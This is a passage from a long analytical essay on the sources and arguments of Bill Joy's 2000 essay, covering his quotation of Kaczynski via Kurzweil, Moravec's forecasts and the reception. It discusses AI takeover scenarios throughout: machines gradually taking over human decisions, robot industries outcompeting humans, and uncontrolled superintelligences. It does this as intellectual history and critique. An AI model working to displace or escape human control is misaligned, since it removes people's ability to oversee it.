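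Some people would also refuse to merge. Kurzweil expects that by 2099 people without implants will be unable to take a meaningful part in conversations with those who have them. In his story, the law protects unenhanced humans out of respect for the past. Like the masses under Kaczynski's kind elite, they would depend on the goodwill of others who were much more powerful.

Kurzweil might reply that none of this matters much, because the machines of 2099 will be people. He expects many of them to descend from copies of human minds and to claim to be human. If he is right, Kaczynski's question about whether humans or machines are in control no longer has a clear answer. Kurzweil largely accepts that machines will come to make the decisions, so the real disagreement seems to be over whether those machines continue humanity. Kurzweil regards them as its next stage. Kaczynski, who thought engineered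 people might be happy but could not be free, would not have accepted the machines as a substitute for humans.

Kurzweil also included Kaczynski in this imagined future. In the chapter on 2029, Molly mentions a "Florence Manifesto" that Kaczynski wrote in pencil in his Colorado prison and a guard smuggled out. It has become a kind of bible for the more extreme opponents of technology, and Molly finds its warnings about microscopic machines that cause disease especially effective.

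Kaczynski kept writing in prison, and in "The techies' wet-dreams," a section of *Anti-Tech Revolution* (Kaczynski, 2016), he accused Kurzweil and others of treating highly speculative ideas about future technology as near certainties and using them to predict a technological utopia within a few decades.

Kaczynski's argument about competition, from the same book, also applies to merger. People who merged with machines but kept some slower human part of themselves might lose out to rivals who had given it up. In 2099 Molly still keeps her old personality for its "sentimental value". Kurzweil doesn't say why competition wouldn't force her to give it up.

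## How do we know Joy took the passage from Kurzweil?

Joy said he took the passage from Kurzweil. He also put Kurzweil's heading above it, and his wording differs from the Washington Post's in the same three small ways as Kurzweil's. The wording alone would leave some doubt, because both men could have copied the same faulty text from the web, but Joy's account and the heading remove nearly all of it.

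### The meeting at Lake Tahoe

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) dates his anxiety about technology to the day he met Kurzweil in the autumn of 1998. Both men were speaking at Telecosm, a conference run by the technology writer George Gilder. After their sessions, Joy was sitting in the hotel bar with John Searle, a Berkeley philosopher who studies consciousness, when Kurzweil came over.

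Kurzweil and Searle had been on a panel together, which Joy had missed, and they continued their argument in the bar. Kurzweil said that technology would improve faster and faster and that people would become robots or fuse with them. Searle answered that this couldn't happen, because robots couldn't be conscious. Joy had always thought of sentient robots as science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil's record as an inventor and was surprised to hear him argue that such robots might come soon.

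Searle's objection would not have helped Joy much with the Kaczynski passage he read next. The machines in it only have to make better decisions than people, which they could presumably do without being conscious.

Kurzweil (2001) describes the same scene in *The 21st Century*, a talk he gave in November 2000. He places the bar at Lake Tahoe, which Joy does not mention, and confirms that Searle was there. He had expected his exchanges with Searle to cause more controversy than his conversation with Joy, but found that fewer people cared about consciousness. Three colleagues interested in nanotechnology had been chiding him for setting Joy on his course.

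Kurzweil told the story again on a panel chaired by Edward Rothstein. According to the transcript, *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), he said his dialogue with Joy had begun in a bar at Lake Tahoe three and a half years earlier. That puts the meeting between mid-1998 and mid-1999, which fits Joy's date. He also said Joy's article came out about eight months after they met, but the gap was about eighteen months. He may have misremembered, or the transcriber may have misheard "eighteen" as "eight".

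Kurzweil gave both accounts after Joy's essay had made the meeting famous, so the essay may have influenced him. But he had no obvious reason to confirm a false story, especially one that his colleagues held against him.

Kurzweil's accounts support only part of Joy's. On the panel, he said that Joy had picked up on the "downside scenarios" in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. But when he describes their conversation in the bar, he doesn't mention a preprint or Kaczynski, so Joy is the only source for those details.

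### The preprint and the book

Joy writes that Kurzweil gave him a partial preprint of the book in the bar. The timing is plausible. Viking published the book in January 1999, and Kurzweil was still working on the endnotes around May 1998, since in one of them he treats a newspaper story of 3 May as current news. By the autumn he could easily have had a nearly finished text to hand out. Gilder had apparently seen a draft too, since Kurzweil thanks him in the acknowledgments for his ideas and as one of the book's readers.

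The preprint probably contained the passage, though Joy doesn't say so explicitly. He says that reading the preprint made him more uneasy, and then that one passage troubled him most. By the time he wrote the essay, he also had the book. He mentions having to turn the page to find Kaczynski's name, and he used to hand the book to friends so they could read the quotation. He could have copied the passage from either version, and their wording may have differed.

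Joy might also have come across the manifesto in 1995. He was a friend of David Gelernter, one of Kaczynski's victims, and felt he could easily have been the next target, so he had more reason than most people to read it. He doesn't say that he had never seen it. But he describes learning the author's name as a discovery, which suggests that he hadn't recognized the passage. Even if he had read the manifesto, he could still have copied the passage from Kurzweil.

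### Joy's footnote

Joy's footnote at the end of the quotation begins "The passage Kurzweil quotes is from Kaczynski's Unabomber Manifesto", which plainly identifies Kurzweil as his source. If Joy had gone back to the manifesto, he would more naturally have cited it directly and thanked Kurzweil for pointing it out.

The rest of the footnote is about the newspapers' decision to publish. Joy quotes Gelernter's memoir *Drawing Life* (1997), in which Gelernter calls the decision tough and says he would have advised against publication, though he is glad nobody asked him. Joy gives the page number for this quotation but no edition, paragraph number or web address for the manifesto, although he includes web addresses in several other notes.

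Joy's notes are uneven, so the missing reference is weak evidence that he had no copy of the manifesto to cite. He also gives no page numbers for his quotations from Kurzweil, Moravec or the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler, and he had their books.

A stronger sign is that Joy quotes no other part of the manifesto. He admits to seeing some merit in Kaczynski's reasoning, but only in "this single passage". Kurzweil, by contrast, also quotes paragraph 121 and comments on the manifesto as a whole.

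### The heading and the cut

Joy printed Kurzweil's heading, "The New Luddite Challenge", above the passage in capitals, as if it were part of the quotation. In the manifesto, FC placed these paragraphs under "The Future", so if Joy had copied the passage from the Post, he would not have found Kurzweil's heading there.

Joy also printed a heading above his quotation from Moravec's *Robot*, so he may have copied whatever stood at the top of each extract. In Kaczynski's case, the heading was misleading. The manifesto has short headings in capitals throughout, so a reader of *Wired* could easily have thought that Kaczynski wrote this one and called his own argument a Luddite challenge.

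The two quotations also cover exactly the same text. Both begin with "First let us postulate" and end with "domestic animals", and both leave out the paragraph numbers. This is weaker evidence than the heading, because paragraphs 172 to 174 form a natural unit for anyone interested in intelligent machines. Two people reading the manifesto separately might well have chosen the same passage.

### The wording

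Apart from punctuation, the three texts differ in only five places in about 600 words:

| Paragraph | The Post's web text | Kurzweil | Joy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 173 | "hand over all power" | "hand over all the power" | "hand over all the power" |
| 173 | "and as machines become" | "and machines become" | "and machines become" |
| 173 | "make more and more of their decisions" | "make more of their decisions" | "make more of their decisions" |
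| 174 | "or to make them" | "or to make them" | "or make them" |
| 174 | "most certainly will not be free" | "most certainly will not be free" | "will most certainly not be free" |

None of these variants changes the argument. The third comes closest to doing so, because "more and more" describes a continuing handover, while "more" could describe a single step, but the rest of the sentence makes Kaczynski's meaning clear enough.

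Editors of old manuscripts use variants like these to work out which copy came from which. If two copies depart from the original in the same places and in the same way, they probably have a common source, or one is the source of the other. Kurzweil and Joy share three departures from the Post's text. Each is small enough to be an accident, but two people would be unlikely to make all three independently.

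The coincidence is smaller than it may seem. The second and third variants are in the same sentence, so one moment of inattention could have caused both. In the Post's version, that sentence also has "more and more" three times, and a copyist could easily drop one.

The pattern across all five rows is better evidence than the three shared variants alone. Joy never agrees with the Post where Kurzweil differs from it. If he had checked the quotation against a good copy of the manifesto, he would probably have corrected at least one of Kurzweil's variants. Instead, he keeps all three and departs from the Post in two more places. A text that has all the errors of another, plus a few more, was usually copied from it.

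But the same pattern would appear if both men had copied the same web text, which already had the three variants, and Joy had then made two slips of his own. The table cannot rule this out, though the heading makes it very unlikely. Joy would have had to take the heading from Kurzweil and the text beneath it from somewhere else, then credit Kurzweil with the quotation in a footnote.

Joy may have introduced the two variants found only in his text as he typed, or an editor at *Wired* may have smoothed the sentences. The variants could also have been in the preprint, if Kurzweil or his publisher corrected the passage before the book came out. They help trace later quotations, because a writer who quotes the passage with "will most certainly not be free" probably copied it from Joy.

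### How reliable are the copies?

The wording in the Kurzweil column comes from an electronic transcription that two admirers of the book circulated, and it has not been checked against a scan of the printed page. The transcription contains errors. The passage is missing a full stop after "Either of two cases might occur" and a comma after "personal computer", and the story of the Luddites that follows is missing more full stops.

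Even so, a careless transcriber is unlikely to have produced the pattern in the table. The transcription matches Joy rather than the Post in the first three rows, and the Post rather than Joy in the last two. The transcriber would have had to arrive at Joy's wording by accident three times, or copy that part of the passage from Joy and the rest from a more accurate text. It is much more likely that all five of the transcription's wordings were in the printed book.

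The wording in Joy's column comes from a copy of the essay on an MIT course website. Whoever converted the essay for the web evidently lost some spaces where italics begin, as in "bookThe Age of Spiritual Machines", but that kind of error would not reverse the order of "will" and "most certainly".

### Where the shared variants began

Kurzweil may have found the three shared variants in a web copy, or he may have introduced them himself. His endnote directs readers to the copy of the full manifesto at Northern Illinois University, but he attached the note to a later remark, that Kaczynski advocates a return to nature, rather than to the quotation, so it doesn't show where he got the passage.

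That file would still be the best place to look. If it contained all three variants, Kurzweil probably copied them from it or from a related copy. If it had the Post's wording, he either used another copy or made the changes himself.

Dictation might also explain the changes in wording. Shortly before the passage, in the same chapter, Kurzweil remarks that he could dictate the rest of the book to speech-recognition software. If he meant this literally and wrote the chapter in order, he read Kaczynski's warning about machines aloud to the software. A person reading aloud might well add a "the" or skip an "as", and the software of 1998 might have missed a short, unstressed word.

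Kurzweil's other extract from the manifesto supports this slightly. In his version of paragraph 121, medical progress "depends on programs in chemistry". Kaczynski almost certainly wrote "progress in chemistry", which sounds similar. But a typist or the people who transcribed Kurzweil's book could have made the same mistake.

The idea that Kurzweil dictated the passage is a conjecture, and probably not the best one. He had little reason to read out 600 words that he could have pasted from a web page. Copies with missing words, such as the one Elliott Parker e-mailed in 1995, were also circulating long before Kurzweil wrote, and dropping one "and more" from a sentence that keeps repeating the phrase is a similar mistake.

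If the variants did begin on the web, they are weaker evidence that Joy took the passage from Kurzweil, because he could have downloaded the same text. Joy's own account and the heading would still be equally strong evidence.

### The mistake about the newspapers

Kurzweil and Joy also describe the manifesto's publication in similar terms. Kurzweil's endnote credits both newspapers, and Joy says they published the manifesto "jointly, under duress", although only the Post printed the full text.

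A shared mistake, like a shared variant, can be a sign of copying, but this one is too common to prove much. *The Unabomber Manifesto* (1995), an electronic copy apparently prepared for Apple's Newton handheld computer, has an introductory note that credits both newspapers with printing the text on 19 September. The note describes the bomber as having escaped capture, so the mistake was in circulation before Kaczynski's arrest in April 1996 and well before Kurzweil wrote his book.

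Joy's version is also more accurate than Kurzweil's. The two publishers did decide together, and McFadden quoted from their joint statement, so Joy may have been referring to the decision when he wrote "jointly". Kurzweil's endnote doesn't mention duress, so Joy must have learned some of the history elsewhere, perhaps from Gelernter's memoir or the news.

### What else Joy took from Kurzweil

Joy found at least one other quotation in Kurzweil's book. Joy's friend Danny Hillis, who had co-founded the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines, said that he was as fond of his body as anyone, but would accept a silicon one if it let him live to 200.

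Joy flew to Los Angeles to have dinner with Hillis and his wife, and went through the ideas and passages that disturbed him. Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Joy says he wasn't altogether surprised, because he remembered Hillis's remark in Kurzweil's book. So although Joy quoted the remark secondhand, he had heard Hillis express much the same attitude in person, a check he didn't have for the passage from Kaczynski.

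Joy also reports Kurzweil's view that humanity has "a better than even chance of making it through". He doesn't give a source, so the words may come from the book, the preprint or a conversation. In any of these cases, Joy would be quoting Kurzweil firsthand.

He sets this estimate beside one by the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more. Joy took that figure from Leslie's own book, *The End of the World* (1996), and gives page numbers. In fact he relied on Kurzweil for rather little of the essay:

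| Material in Joy's essay | Where Joy found it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Kaczynski's passage | Kurzweil's book or its preprint | Joy's account, the heading and the wording |
| Hillis on a silicon body | Kurzweil's book | Joy's account |
| Kurzweil's odds of survival | Kurzweil, in print or in person | Joy names Kurzweil but no work |
| Moravec on robots and humans | *Robot* | Joy's account |
| Drexler on dangerous replicators | *Engines of Creation* | Joy read it in the 1980s and again after the summer of 1999 |
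| Leslie's estimate of the extinction risk | *The End of the World* | Page numbers in a note |
| Gelernter on publishing the manifesto | *Drawing Life* | Page number in a note |
| The physicist Luis Alvarez on missile defense | An article by Arthur C. Clarke | Joy quotes Clarke's report of the remark |

Drexler's book is the most important of these for Joy's argument, because it describes how tiny machines that copy themselves might destroy the living world. Kurzweil cites it too, but Joy did not need Kurzweil to lead him to it. Joy had spoken at a nanotechnology conference in 1989, nine years before they met. He returned to the book when the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him in the summer of 1999 that electronics on the scale of single molecules had become practical.

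Joy also quoted Alvarez secondhand, using Clarke's report that Alvarez had described supporters of a national missile shield as clever people without common sense. The quotations from Alvarez and Hillis are each about a sentence long, so readers lose little by getting them secondhand. But Kaczynski's passage is about 600 words of connected reasoning from the middle of a larger argument that Joy's readers could not see.

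## Where did Joy get Moravec's claim that robots will succeed us?

Joy took the claim from Moravec's own book, *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind*. Joy says he found the book around the time he was showing friends the Kaczynski passage, and that it gave him more material to try out on them. He quotes three paragraphs from it, just under 200 words in total.

Joy doesn't say what led him to Moravec's *Robot*. It could have been Kurzweil, whose notes cite Moravec's earlier *Mind Children*. But Kurzweil's book was almost finished when *Robot* came out, so he can hardly have supplied the quotation. Joy could also have heard of *Robot* from its reviews. Moravec's synopsis, *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, lists reviews in the Washington Post in November 1998, *Wired* in December and the New York Times in January 1999.

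### The marsupials and the market

The quotation begins with the natural history of South America, which had its own marsupials (mammals that mostly raise their young in pouches) while the isthmus of Panama was under water, including counterparts of rats, deer and tigers. Then the isthmus rose, and placental mammals, whose young develop for longer in the womb, came down from the north. Moravec says that the placentals' bodies and brains were only slightly more effective, but that they eliminated almost all the marsupials within a few thousand years.

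He expects something similar to happen to people in a completely free market:

1. Robot industries compete with one another for matter, energy and space.
2. Their bidding drives prices beyond human reach.
3. People can no longer afford what they need to live.
4. Biological humans die out.

Nobody attacks anybody in this argument. People starve as a side effect of competition among robot companies.

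The natural history is shaky. The exchange of animals between the two continents went on for millions of years, and many of the South American mammals that died out were placentals themselves. About a hundred species of opossum, which are marsupials, live in Central and South America today, and one has spread as far north as Canada.

The economic argument could hold even if the example is bad, but its third step is also weak, because people who owned land or shares in the robot industries would grow richer as prices rose. Moravec knew this. In an earlier essay, *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993), he points out that a company can replace its workers with something more efficient, but its owners remain unless they sell. So in a free market, the robots would first squeeze out the people who owned nothing.

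Moravec ends the quoted paragraphs with some reassurance. He argues that real markets are not completely free, because governments collect taxes, and that with the right taxes people could live "in high style" on the work of robots, "perhaps for a long while".

### What Moravec proposed

Moravec had worked out much of this part of *Robot* in the 1993 essay. The essay has a section with the same heading as Joy's quotation, "The Short Run (early 2000s)", followed by "The Medium Run (around 2050)" and "The Long Run (2100 and beyond)". He evidently reused some of the text, since the essay contains, almost word for word, a sentence on the diversity of the "post-biological world" that The Futurist's review *Robots* (1999) quotes from the book. The marsupials are not in the essay, so he probably added them later.

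Joy printed the short-run heading above his quotation from Moravec but left out the two later headings, so a reader of *Wired* might think Moravec expected robots to squeeze people out of existence in the early 2000s.

The essay's discussion of the short run is about unemployment. Robots take over farming and manufacturing, and almost everyone earns a living by amusing other people. Moravec thinks this cannot last, because the money people spend on food and goods goes to industries that employ nobody and buy no entertainment. In the extreme case, robots would fill warehouses with things that nobody could afford. He suggests that governments tax the robot companies, pay out the money as pensions, and gradually lower the retirement age "towards birth". He also mentions a proposal by James Albus, a government automation expert, to give every citizen stock in trusts that own automated industries.

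Under this plan, the whole human race has retired by about 2050. Moravec's models are the rich oil states of the Persian Gulf, where foreign workers do most of the labor, and Switzerland, where prosperity has kept people of different languages and religions at peace. James Case confirms in *Progress in Robotics* (2000), a review for SIAM News, that *Robot* also makes the comparison with the Gulf states.

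People would keep their pensions only as long as they could control the companies that paid for them. Joy reports that Moravec wanted laws decreeing that the robot industries be "nice", and adds a footnote on the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to harm a human. Moravec does invoke Asimov, but the scheme in his essay is more elaborate:

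- Only humans can vote, however intelligent the machines become.
- Programmers build the law into each company's basic motives, perhaps including the whole of corporate law and provisions on human rights.
- "Police" clauses oblige law-abiding companies to act together against a rogue one.
- Antitrust rules limit collusion and make overgrown companies split up.
- People may improve their bodies within broad human limits, but anyone who wants to become a robot must give up the legal rights of a human and leave Earth, with a payment large enough to start a home in space.

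The rule about leaving Earth addresses a danger that Joy cites from *Robot*, the danger of a human "once transformed into an unbounded superintelligent robot". In the essay, Moravec gives nearly the same warning and then offers the rule as a compromise, but Joy includes only the warning.

Moravec called the design of the machines and their laws "the most important thing humanity ever does" in a 1995 interview with Charles Platt for *Wired*. Elon University excerpts the interview in a collection of predictions.

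His own forecasts give reasons to doubt that people could manage it. He expects computers to take over policy making, law and engineering, so voters would have to rely on machines to draft, and probably to check, the rules that bind machines. He also expects companies to understand their customers so well that they can steer them "like adults redirecting toddlers". Those customers are also voters, so the companies could influence the people who are supposed to control them.

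### Is Moravec "surprisingly supportive" of Kaczynski?

Joy describes Moravec's material as "surprisingly supportive of Kaczynski's argument". The two men reach similar conclusions, but by different arguments:

| | Kaczynski's dependence argument | Moravec's succession argument |
|---|---|---|
| Why machines gain ground | People hand them decisions because they decide better | Robot industries outbid people for resources |
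| What people lose | Control | Their livelihood, and eventually their existence |
| Whether people benefit on the way | Yes, each decision brings better results | Yes, if governments tax the robots |
| What might delay the outcome | He suggests nothing | Taxes, and laws built into the machines |
| How he regards the outcome | As a disaster | As the next stage of evolution |

Moravec's argument would work even if people never delegated decisions to machines, and Kaczynski's would work in an economy with no markets, so refuting one wouldn't refute the other. Moravec therefore gives Joy a separate reason to worry but doesn't confirm Kaczynski's.

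Moravec does strengthen the dependence argument on one point. He makes competition the reason people would go on delegating to machines. This reason is missing from paragraph 173, though Kaczynski later used it in *Anti-Tech Revolution*.

The two arguments conflict on another point, because Kaczynski denies that people can depend on machines and still control them. Moravec's "breathing room" requires governments that can still tax and restrain the robot industries. It would end if, as Kaczynski's argument implies, people eventually depended on those industries too heavily to threaten them. But if Moravec is right that laws can restrain the industries for a long while, Kaczynski is wrong that dependence rules out control.

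The comfortable retirement Moravec describes for humanity also resembles the society in paragraph 174, where a kind elite looks after everybody. Kaczynski says people there will have sunk to the status of domestic animals. According to The Futurist, Moravec muses in *Robot* that people may end up like animals in a nature preserve, or pets. But he doesn't think they will mind. Moravec argues that life as hunter-gatherers prepared people well to be idle and rich, because in a good climate an afternoon of fishing or picking berries could feed them for days. Case reports Moravec's claim in *Robot* that Stone Age villagers typically worked two to four hours a day.

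Moravec's evidence that people can be content without hard work is hardly better than Kaczynski's evidence for the power process, which implies the opposite. The contented citizens of the Gulf states show that many people can enjoy such a life, at least for a generation, but we can't infer from their example what happens when machines are better than people at everything, including the hobbies and sciences that leisured people take up.

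Moravec's essay also resembles the omitted paragraphs of the manifesto. He describes an economy in which people amuse each other, much like the one in paragraph 176, where they shine each other's shoes. Joy had probably never seen that paragraph.

Joy was probably most struck that the claim came from Moravec, who had spent his career building robots and looked forward to their success, so nobody could dismiss him as a Luddite. Moravec also did not get his ideas from Kaczynski, since he had published *Mind Children* seven years before the manifesto appeared. His testimony therefore carries some weight. But enthusiasts can exaggerate a technology's power just as its enemies can, and Moravec and Kaczynski both assume machines that outperform people. Their agreement about what would follow is not evidence that anyone will build such machines.

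### Did Moravec think humans face extinction?

Joy summarizes Moravec's view as that robots will eventually succeed us and "that humans clearly face extinction". This is broadly accurate for biological humans. In his synopsis of the book, Moravec says robots could "displace us from existence" rather quickly. He thinks people should give the machines every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". He says that, with planning, people can arrange a comfortable retirement "before we fade away", under the care of "tame" superintelligences, but that the future belongs to "wild" ones that no human law constrains.

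Moravec was blunter in the 1995 interview. He described robots that live in space, compete to outthink each other and expand toward Earth, transforming matter as they go. "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions," he said, according to Elon University's excerpt.

Joy's "clearly" is a little strong, since in the synopsis Moravec describes what robots *could* do. Later in the essay, Joy more cautiously says Moravec believes "we may well not survive" the encounter. There he also says that Moravec "agrees" with the historian George Dyson, who suspects that nature is on the side of the machines. Unlike Dyson, though, Moravec does not put himself on the side of nature.

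The more serious omission is Moravec's reason for welcoming the robots. He regards them as "mind children", built in the image of their makers, and says they will embody humanity's best hope for the long term, as biological children did for earlier generations. In *Mind Children*, Moravec had written that humanity faces "not oblivion" but a "postbiological" world, in which its "artificial progeny" have taken its place. He thinks the human line will continue in a different form, and some people will join it by becoming machines themselves.

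In his essay, Joy writes that if people downloaded themselves into machines, the robots "would in no sense be our children". He never mentions that Moravec thought they would be, so readers see Moravec's prediction of human extinction without the belief that made it acceptable to him.

Joy has the stronger argument, at least if events go as Moravec predicts. Parents do not usually die because their children have outbid them for food. Children also resemble their parents, whereas Moravec expects the wild robots to redesign themselves repeatedly, with no human voters to direct them. In the 1993 essay, he hopes that they will remain decent because a good reputation is valuable to anyone who lives very long. But a robot's reputation among other superintelligent robots might not depend on how it treated people.

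Joy also misuses Moravec's timeline. He discusses the idea that humanity should protect itself by colonizing space, and says that if we take Kurzweil and Moravec "at their word", this might be necessary by the middle of the century. But Moravec expected the long retirement to begin then. In his scheme, Earth is protected and the dangerous machines live in space, so people who left Earth to escape the machines would be moving toward them.

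Reviewers of *Robot* tended to err in the opposite direction. *The Futurist* opened with the promise of a "long, idyllic retirement", and Case was most interested in what would happen to work. He said at the start that Moravec expects robots to inherit the earth, but never mentioned that humans might die out.

### Moravec's reply

Moravec answered Joy in person almost at once, when both men and Kurzweil spoke at a Stanford symposium on 1 April 2000 organized by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Zero Powers (2000) had forwarded the announcement to a mailing list a few days earlier, in *Will spiritual robots replace humanity by 2100?*

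In his talk, transcribed in *will spiritual robots replace humanity by 2100*, Moravec did not complain that Joy had misrepresented his book. He attributed the worry about new technologies largely to fear of change. On terrorism, he said that Alfred Nobel must have had similar concerns about dynamite, and that Kaczynski had shown that people can use technologies "to do ridiculous things". But he argued that societies develop defenses, much as organisms evolved immune systems. A man-made disease might do considerable damage, he said, but perhaps a thousand times as many people would work on stopping it as had worked on creating it.

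This is a reasonable answer to the fear of a single terrorist, provided enough people survive to mount the defense. It does not answer the argument Joy had quoted from *Robot*, which involves no crime or attack. Moravec added that people could escape biological dangers altogether by becoming "non-biological", but this would protect them only by turning them into the successors to humanity that he predicted.

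Moravec agreed with Joy that the new technologies need no rare materials and that people can develop them on a small scale. Joy saw this as a reason to give them up, but Moravec concluded that the chance of stopping them was "essentially zero", because any company that made a process slightly better would grow by taking business from its rivals. He recalled a slogan from American industry in the 1980s: "Either automate, emigrate, or evaporate."

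Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia* reports that Raj Reddy, who founded the robotics institute where Moravec worked, said none of the predictions of Joy, Kurzweil or Moravec would come true, because he didn't see society investing billions of dollars in robots that exceed human abilities.

At Stanford, Moravec described a robot vacuum cleaner that he hoped to see before 2010. Its sales would pay for larger household robots with arms, which would lead to machines that could learn, then to machines that could imagine the results of their actions, and finally to machines that could reason. Customers would buy each generation because it was useful. This plan is closer to Kaczynski's argument than anything in the paragraphs Joy quoted from Moravec, because people would bring about the final outcome through a series of sensible choices without ever having to choose it.

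## What did Joy make of the argument, and how did his critics reply?

Joy read the passage as a warning about unintended consequences. But most of his essay is about the danger that an accident or a malicious person might release something that copies itself. He proposed that people give up the most dangerous technologies. His critics mostly argued about that proposal, or about whether the technologies would work, and few replied to the dependence argument.

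### Unintended consequences

Joy explains Kaczynski's vision with examples from medicine and public health. Overuse of antibiotics produced bacteria the drugs could not kill, and attempts to wipe out malarial mosquitoes with DDT produced mosquitoes that could survive it. Joy thinks such surprises happen because the systems involved have many interacting parts, which makes the effects of a change hard to predict.

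These examples partly fit the dependence argument. A doctor who prescribes an antibiotic may well help the patient, and the harm comes only from a great many prescriptions. Likewise, people in Kaczynski's passage gain something each time they leave a decision to a machine. But antibiotics and DDT became less effective, whereas Kaczynski's machines keep improving. His argument also doesn't require anything unexpected to happen, since people lose control by predictably choosing the better result each time.

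The difference matters to Joy's own work. He says he is still trying to make software more reliable because he believes this will make the world safer. If he came to believe the opposite, he says, he would be morally obliged to stop. The dependence argument gives him some reason to believe the opposite, though he never makes the connection. People are more likely to leave decisions to a machine they can trust, so more reliable software would speed up the drift that Kaczynski describes.

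Joy's experience had taught him to expect failure. He found software so fragile that he had never felt he was designing an intelligent machine, and he suspected that people overestimate their ability to design things. His fear that intelligent machines would turn out badly differed from Kaczynski's, which was about what would happen if they did everything their designers hoped.

### From drift to mass destruction

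Joy treats Kaczynski first as the source of an argument and later as an example of the kind of person he fears. The change comes when Joy remembers *The White Plague*, a Frank Herbert novel in which a molecular biologist goes mad after his family is murdered and releases a new disease. "We're lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician, not a molecular biologist," Joy remarks.

Joy's main argument runs as follows:

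1. Engineered organisms, tiny machines and robots could all copy themselves, so one release could grow out of control, whereas a bomb explodes only once.
2. Nuclear weapons required rare materials and secret information, and biological and chemical weapons tended to require large-scale work.
3. GNR will require little more than knowledge, which people can copy freely.
4. Individuals and small groups will therefore be able to cause destruction on a scale that only states could manage before.

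He calls this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He argues that it is harder to contain than the older kind because companies are developing GNR for profit, whereas governments developed most of the older weapons in their own laboratories.

The argument fits some of the three technologies better than others. In genetics, Joy worried most about an artificial plague, which a small group might plausibly make. In nanotechnology, he worried most about "gray goo", Drexler's runaway replicators, which a simple laboratory accident might release. He thought the breakthrough needed to build such machines was quite likely within twenty years, a prediction that proved too early. In robotics, he expected computers a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000 by 2030, and thought they might make an intelligent robot possible. But a lone terrorist is much less likely to build a new robot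 species than a new germ, and robotics is the only one of the three technologies that Kaczynski's machine scenarios require.

| | Kaczynski's dependence argument | Joy's main argument |
|---|---|---|
| How the harm happens | Gradually, through decisions that each bring a benefit | Perhaps suddenly, through an accident or an attack |
| Who gains power | The machines | Anyone with the necessary knowledge |
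| What the technology does | Works as people hoped | Escapes control, or serves a malicious user |
| Remedy | End industrial society | Give up certain technologies |

Some of Kaczynski's reasoning remains after this change. Joy writes that in each of the three fields "small, individually sensible advances" add up to great power and great danger. He also describes the development of the atomic bomb as a kind of drift. Physicists began the work because they feared Hitler would get the bomb first, but they continued after Germany surrendered, and Joy thinks the most likely reason is that the project had gathered momentum. He quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson's view that the United States dropped the bomb because nobody had the courage or foresight to say no.

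The atomic bomb project at Los Alamos is a better parallel to the passage than DDT, but it covers only the first part of the argument. The physicists could have stopped work without endangering their own survival, whereas in Kaczynski's final stage, turning off the machines would amount to suicide. Joy believes people can still change course, though he thinks the last chance is approaching.

Joy also comes close to Kaczynski's idea of the power process, apparently without knowing it. Near the end of the essay, he quotes a definition of happiness, which he attributes to the Greeks, as the exercise of one's vital powers in a life that gives them scope. He concludes that people need meaningful challenges and should find creative outlets other than perpetual economic growth. Kaczynski would probably have called many of those outlets surrogate activities.

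### Can people give up only the dangerous parts?

Joy arrives at relinquishment by rejecting the alternatives. Space colonists might take the dangers with them, and would leave most people behind. Drexler had proposed a shield of tiny machines as a sort of immune system for the living world, but Joy answers that the shield might attack the living world itself. The only realistic course he sees is to limit the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

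His model is the American decision to abandon biological weapons unilaterally. By Joy's account, the United States reasoned that the weapons would take enormous effort to create but that rogue states or terrorists could then easily copy them, so the country would be safer if it never created them. International conventions on biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993 followed. For GNR, Joy wants inspections like those for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale. He also wants a code of conduct, similar to the Hippocratic oath, that would require scientists to expose violations. He admits that companies would have to reveal secrets and that everyone would lose some privacy.

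Biological weapons are a less encouraging precedent than Joy suggests. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention banning them, then secretly ran a vast weapons program. The convention also had no inspection system of its own. And germ weapons had no commercial value to the governments that gave them up, whereas Joy expects GNR to be enormously profitable.

Kaczynski would have had a more basic objection. Joy's plan assumes that people can, at least to some extent, keep the good parts of technology without the bad, which Kaczynski denies in paragraph 121 of the manifesto. Joy never answers this objection, although Kurzweil had quoted it a few pages after the passage.

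Joy comes near this point when he admits that GNR technologies "do not divide clearly into commercial and military uses", but he treats this as a difficulty for inspectors. Kaczynski would have seen it as a reason to expect Joy's whole plan to fail, since the knowledge that helps a laboratory make a vaccine may also help it make a disease.

A defender of Joy could reply that Kaczynski's example of medicine in paragraph 121 suggests only that a society that gave up part of biology would lose some cures, not all of medicine. Relinquishment can still be worthwhile if people are willing to lose some good parts with the bad.

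Even a successful treaty might do little about dependence on machines. Inspectors could look for a forbidden germ or a machine that copies itself, but they would find it much harder to tell when a company, a court or a ministry had left too many decisions to its computers, because each computer would be legal and useful. To prevent such dependence, people would have to limit their use of intelligent machines or refrain from building them, and Joy doesn't say where the limit would be.

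Joy's remedy might even make Kaczynski's other case, rule by an elite, more likely. To stop small groups from misusing knowledge, somebody would have to watch laboratories and computer networks everywhere. Joy worries about the loss of privacy but not about what the watchers might do with their power.

### The reception

The day before the magazine went on sale, Garreau (2000) wrote in the Washington Post article *From Internet Scientist, a Preview of Extinction* (12 March) that Joy thought new technologies could cause "something like extinction" within two generations. The next day, Markoff (2000) called Joy "an unlikely prophet" who was breaking ranks with a self-congratulatory industry.

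Joy spent much of the year repeating the warning. Karin (2000), the director of a national supercomputing partnership, mentions a CNN interview and forums at the Aspen Institute. *Our Technological Future* (Dixon, 2000) reports that by October Joy was addressing the subject in articles and talks at least once a week and was about to lecture at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Dixon discussed the dangers at length but found little practical advice in Joy's essay beyond relinquishment.

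*Wired* printed a sample of the responses in July. The introduction to *Rants & Raves* (2000), the magazine's letters page, cited the volume and intelligence of the replies as a sign that people were "up to the challenge". Four longer replies show how differently readers understood what Joy had asked them to discuss.

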